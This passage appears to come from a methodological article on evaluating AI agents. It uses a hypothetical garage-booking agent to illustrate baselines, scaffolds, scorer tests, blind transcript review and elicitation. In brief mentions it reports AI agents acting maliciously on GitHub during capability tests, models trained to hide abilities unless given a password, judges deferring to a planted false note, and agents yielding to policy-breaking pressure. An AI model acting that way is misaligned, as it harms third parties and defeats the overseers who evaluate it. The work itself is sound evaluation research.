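Reading the code might take a day. A language model can write the first draft, but a person still has to check it. In a test by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, a model classified 13 or 14 of 15 decisions correctly on each of three tries. The agent may also get some help from outside the scaffold. For physics agents, *HEPTABENCH* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026) separately records the task, the supporting material, the model, the control program, any specialist tools and the service that hosts the model, so that a team can change one and hold the others fixed.

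### 3. Run trivial agents through the same scaffold

The garage's fixed script orders the standard kit of parts and books the repair for five days later. It has to run in the full scaffold so that it gets the same help from the code as the model does. The script completes 205 of the 500 tasks, or 41%.

The full system completed 180 of the 205 tasks that the script completed and 180 of the 295 that the script failed. The second result, 61%, is better evidence of skill because the standard routine gives a wrong answer on those tasks.

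The team should also try an empty reply, random valid actions and a few simple rules. None of these needs a model, so they take little more than programming time. In the ComtradeBench experiment with a shrinking request limit, a short rule that kept track of how many requests were left did exactly as well as GPT-5.

### 4. Run at least two levels of scaffold

The minimal scaffold leaves all five decisions to the model. It keeps the model's earlier reasoning and summarises old history as the model's developer intended, because a scaffold without these features kept models from showing much of their ability on ARC-AGI-3. The team therefore can't attribute the garage's 38% to lost memory.

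An evaluation that keeps a model's memory doesn't necessarily need the developer's whole product. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product did better than METR's own scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and one of those scaffolds was a very simple loop.

A second scaffold roughly doubles the cost of model runs. It can also introduce difficulties unrelated to the claim, as when Llama failed on ComtradeBench because it had to copy out every record. The team should limit the scaffold to clerical work and have the model make the decisions.

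### 5. Vary seeds and starting states

Each garage job comes in five versions, with different stock levels, delivery times and free bays. The team also reruns 50 of the tasks four more times unchanged, to separate successes due to favourable starting conditions from those due to a lucky choice by the model.

The 500 tasks give less certainty than their number suggests because they are five versions each of 100 jobs. If all the results were independent, the 95% interval for the full system would run from 68% to 76%. If the five versions of a job always succeeded or failed together, the team would effectively have only 100 results, and the interval would run from 63% to 80%. The correct width is probably somewhere between these two.

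Widely varying scores on one task can also reveal a fault in the test. METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on successive attempts. The instructions may be ambiguous, the software may sometimes crash, or a lucky guess may earn most of the marks.

This is usually the most expensive step. The garage needs 1,700 model runs: 500 for each of the three model results in the first table, and 200 repeats. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports average costs per run from under $1 for easy cybersecurity challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. At those prices, 1,700 runs would cost from under $1,700 to nearly $170,000.

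### 6. Alter the environment

In every task, the team now delays a part after the agent has booked the repair. In half the tasks, the part will miss the booked day, so the agent has to move the repair. In the other half, the part will still arrive in time, so the agent should leave the booking alone. A short program confirms that every altered task still has a solution.

The full system completes 50% of these tasks: 66% of those where the booking should stay and 34% of those where it has to move. The script never moves a booking, so it can't have produced the 34%. But the code sends an alert about each delay, and a simple rule could then check the new date and move the booking if necessary. The result shows that the system sometimes adapts, but not that the model made a new plan.

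To test the model, the team would have to run the altered tasks with the minimal scaffold too, which would take another 500 runs. It would also need changes that are less routine, such as two jobs competing for the same late part.

### 7. Score against ground truth

The team should test the scorer before it pays for any model runs. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues do this with fabricated submissions: a correct one, an empty one, one with invented data, one full of duplicates, and a correct one with a report that contradicts it. The scorer should give both correct submissions full marks, regardless of the report, and give the other three lower marks. They tried a similar set on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models write valid tool requests. Its scorer accepted the correct request in all 400 cases and rejected all the incorrect ones.

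For the garage, useful forgeries include a booking one day before the last part arrives and a duplicate order for the same part. Since the team built the simulated suppliers, a program can compute the right answer to every task. Computing the right answer is much harder for work such as writing a report, where experts may have to grade each result and will sometimes disagree.

### 8. Read transcripts without knowing the outcome

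A reader who knows that a run succeeded is likely to find good reasons for what the agent did. *Lessons from Luck*, a study of how agents learn from their own runs, describes two relevant findings about people. We tend to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew at the time, which psychologists call *outcome bias*. We also find an outcome more predictable once we know it. (*Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites work from 1988 and 1975 for these.)

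Models that read transcripts have a related weakness. *Grounded but Not Immune* gave model judges the tools to check an agent's work, then added a false note saying that an expert had already reached a verdict. The note reversed up to 40% of a judge's previously correct verdicts. When a Claude judge changed its verdict, it had usually investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note.

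The garage's readers therefore get the transcripts in random order, without scores. For each delay, they record whether the model wrote down the new delivery date and whether its next action fitted that date. The blinding is imperfect because a message such as "booking rejected" reveals the outcome.

The team then matches the readers' notes to the scores. In 40 of the failed runs with the minimal scaffold, the model had chosen the right parts and day but sent the booking in a format the system rejected. Counting those runs as successes would raise the score from 38% to 46%, and the team publishes both figures.

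Evaluators can rarely read every transcript. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 of them, many as long as a novel. One agent in that set refused the task in 10% of its attempts, which a pass rate would record as inability. Teams can use models to screen transcripts first, but people need to check a sample. In joint tests by several national institutes, two model judges' verdicts on the safety of agents' runs differed from those of human readers roughly 23% and 28% of the time. A judge also needs access to the agent's steps. In a small experiment, *trajectory-judge* (2026) found that judges given only an agent's final reply couldn't detect faults that left the reply unchanged. A judge that checked each step caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs.

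### 9. Publish the scaffold, all runs and human interventions

Readers can't judge a score without knowing how many runs the team discarded or who helped the agent. The garage's team publishes its code, settings and prompts, along with every run and score. It also discloses that it restarted 12 runs after the supplier simulator crashed and that it rewrote one instruction after seeing early results.

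Publishing logs can expose private data and trade secrets, and future models may train on the tasks. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing names and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. A team can also publish the logs of some tasks and keep others for later tests.

### Which claims survive

The garage can report that the full system completes about 72% of tasks like these, considerably more than the script, and that the model completes at least 38% when it makes every decision itself. The 38% is lower than the script's 41%, but this doesn't show that the model is worse than the script, because the script ran with the full scaffold.

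The results don't support the original claim. The system adapted to about a third of the delays that mattered, with code pointing them out, and the team never tested whether the model could adapt without that code. The model may well be able to plan repairs, but this evaluation hasn't shown that it can.

The model's share of the 72% depends on how it is calculated. Subtracting the script's 41% leaves 31 points for the model, which is the gain from replacing this particular script with the model in the full scaffold. Starting with the 38% that the model achieved with minimal help leaves 34 points for the scaffold, which is what the full scaffold adds for this particular model.

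The team also never ran the script in the minimal scaffold. Suppose it had scored *x*% there. Replacing the script with the model would then add

72 − 41 = 31 points with the full scaffold

38 − *x* points with the minimal scaffold

The two results agree only if *x* is 7. If *x* is 30, the model adds 31 points in one scaffold and 8 in the other, and the 23-point difference comes from the combination of model and scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list such combined effects separately from the effects of the model and the scaffold alone. Even when the two results agree, a better script would make the model's contribution look smaller.

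In HEPTABENCH, specialist tools raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on eight symbolic physics calculations from 8% to 79%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in every trial without the tools, so they could not raise its score. Any figure for how much the tools help therefore applies only to the model tested.

The 22-point fall after the perturbation doesn't measure how much of the 72% came from habit either, because a job with a late part may just be harder.

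### The validity card

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues have turned part of this procedure into a program, BenchAudit, which produces a *validity card* for a benchmark. Each item on the card reads "pass", "fail" or "not probed", and an item that nobody has checked never counts as a pass. Three items decide what a score can support:

- The scorer must give correct work a higher mark than every worse submission in the forged set.
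- The model must make every decision that the claim concerns, and its choices must vary and affect the result.
- Someone else must be able to reproduce the runs exactly from the task and the seed.

| Result of the audit | Permitted claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All three items pass | The model's ability | ComtradeBench after its repair, within limits |
| The scorer passes, but the scaffold makes some of the decisions | Performance of this model with this scaffold | τ-bench |
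| The scorer grades only form and the agent's own report | Ability to produce a report in the required form | ComtradeBench as first released |
| The scorer checks requests against a specification, and nobody has audited the scaffold | Ability to write valid requests | Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard |

The garage's 72% belongs in the second row. Its 38% would qualify for the first row if the runs were reproducible. It makes more sense to apply that requirement to the tasks, the faults and the scoring of saved runs, because requiring the runs themselves to be reproducible would rule out most commercial models, whose output can vary even at temperature zero.

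BenchAudit's verdict on τ-bench is also questionable. It fails τ-bench on decision ownership because the models' scores differed between scaffolds, but those differences weren't statistically significant, and scores can change between scaffolds for reasons other than who makes the decisions.

The card takes little work. Each of the three benchmarks needed between 111 and 196 lines of its own code, and the audit takes seconds. But passing the card doesn't prove planning, since a reactive policy could pass all three items, so the team still needs step 6 to establish that.

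### Matching the controls to the purpose

Few teams need every step at full strength. What they can skip depends on what they will use the result for.

| | Comparing models | Buying an agent | Limits of a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The same for every model, or several in a grid | The one the buyer will use | The strongest available |
| Trivial agents | Show which tasks can't separate the models | May be a cheaper alternative | Prevent false alarms |
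| Altered environment | Useful if the claim is about planning | Changes that the buyer expects | Variations an attacker would meet |
| Main result | Average, with its uncertainty | Reliability and cost per completed task | Any real success, at several budgets |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. A team can use one scaffold for all the models, or it can run every model with every scaffold and report how often the ranking changes. The first design takes fewer runs. If the models have different built-in memory features, the team can publish one result with those features and one without, as ARC Prize does.

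A tight token limit can also hide the difference between newer and older models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. AISI measures ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For one recent model on cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

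When deciding whether to buy an agent, the garage's owner needs to know how often the whole system mishandles a booking, what each completed job costs, and whether the script, at 41%, would be good enough for routine repairs. The owner doesn't need to know how much of the 72% is due to the model. Systems with similar success rates can differ greatly in cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, while the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times.

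A buyer should also test for problems the benchmark leaves out. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 airline tasks in which a simulated customer pushed the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal reliability scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

A weak scaffold is a mistake when an evaluation is meant to find the limits of a dangerous ability, because an attacker won't use one. Evaluators call the work of bringing out a model's full ability *elicitation*. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends better prompts, external tools, selecting from several attempts, and teams of agents that criticise one another. It also recommends a baseline and a pilot study, so that evaluators can tell which of these techniques helped. According to AISI, research suggests that such techniques can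 improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

METR's guidelines from 2024 describe how to do this without tuning the scaffold to the test. The team improves its agent on one set of tasks and measures it on another. It then sorts the remaining failures into three kinds:

- *Spurious failures* have an easy fix that would work on any task, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions or a refusal that a little training would remove. The team fixes them even during the final test, or counts the run as a success.
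- *Real failures* have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept. The team tries to reduce them beforehand but leaves any that appear in the final test.
- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others, such as making the agent check its work less often. The team can treat them either way, within set rules.

METR would probably class the garage's 40 rejected bookings as spurious. The team then reads every test run that fell short of the best possible score, explains what went wrong, and states that it knows of no easy way to do much better. Ideally, another team tries to prove it wrong. METR also suggests checking the elicitation method on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the method can't recover an ability the model is known to have, its failure to find an ability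 in another model is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

The token limit is another part of elicitation. In AISI's tests, models solved about 8% of cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and no model completed one particular long simulated attack with less than 30 million. AISI therefore recommends plotting success against token budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is a lower bound on what the agent can do.

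A test can't establish an upper bound on what a model can do. It can only find the best result so far, so evaluators have to judge how much better a result someone else might get from the model. METR asks them to add a safety margin and justify it.

Strong elicitation can also cause harm. AISI allowed internet access in its cybersecurity tests and had the model providers' safeguards switched off to measure the models' maximum ability. During one evaluation, agents acted maliciously on GitHub, the live software development platform, and AISI had to work with the company to clean up.

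### Tested steps, proposals and conflicts

The evidence is strongest for steps 3, 5 and 7. Trivial agents have exposed faults in several benchmarks, repeated runs have shown how far scores vary by chance, and forged submissions have revealed scorers that reward bad work. Support for steps 2 and 4 comes mainly from ComtradeBench and ARC-AGI-3. Step 6 is better at exposing fixed scripts than at distinguishing planning from a good rule of thumb.

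Step 8 rests on indirect evidence. A false note misleads model judges, and people show outcome bias in other settings, but neither finding measures how much blind reading improves human verdicts on agents. METR calls its own guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and says it hadn't yet tested whether its categories of failure were natural groups. The complete nine-step procedure is also only a proposal.

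Some of the steps interfere with each other. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that human readers not know what results the researchers expect. It also recommends choosing transcripts by score, for example successes that took suspiciously few steps. A team can do both if one person chooses the transcripts and another reads them in random order. Deciding whether a failure was spurious requires knowing that the run failed, so the team has to do this after the blind reading.

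Choosing which transcripts to review by their scores can also distort the results. Kirgis and colleagues looked for faulty tasks in τ-bench's airline set, partly by looking at tasks that almost every agent failed, and found faults in 25 of the 50. Removing these tasks raised the average chance of five successes in a row from 20.8% to 40.0%. The faults were real, but dropping half the tasks doubles any score if no agent passed the dropped ones, whether or not they were faulty. To avoid this bias, a team has to search just as hard for faults in the tasks that agents pass.

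METR's guidelines are deliberately lopsided in the same way, since they let evaluators repair failures but not lower the total by excluding runs. That makes sense when testing for a dangerous ability, where underestimating is the worse error, but a company that used the same rule to advertise its product would overstate what the product can do.

The hardest conflict is over money, because more seeds, more scaffolds and larger token budgets all draw on the same funds. ARC Prize caps each official evaluation at $10,000 and runs it once. If the garage could afford only half of its 1,700 runs, it would do better to keep all 100 jobs and drop some versions of each. A team looking for a dangerous ability might instead spend the money on a few very long runs of the hardest tasks.
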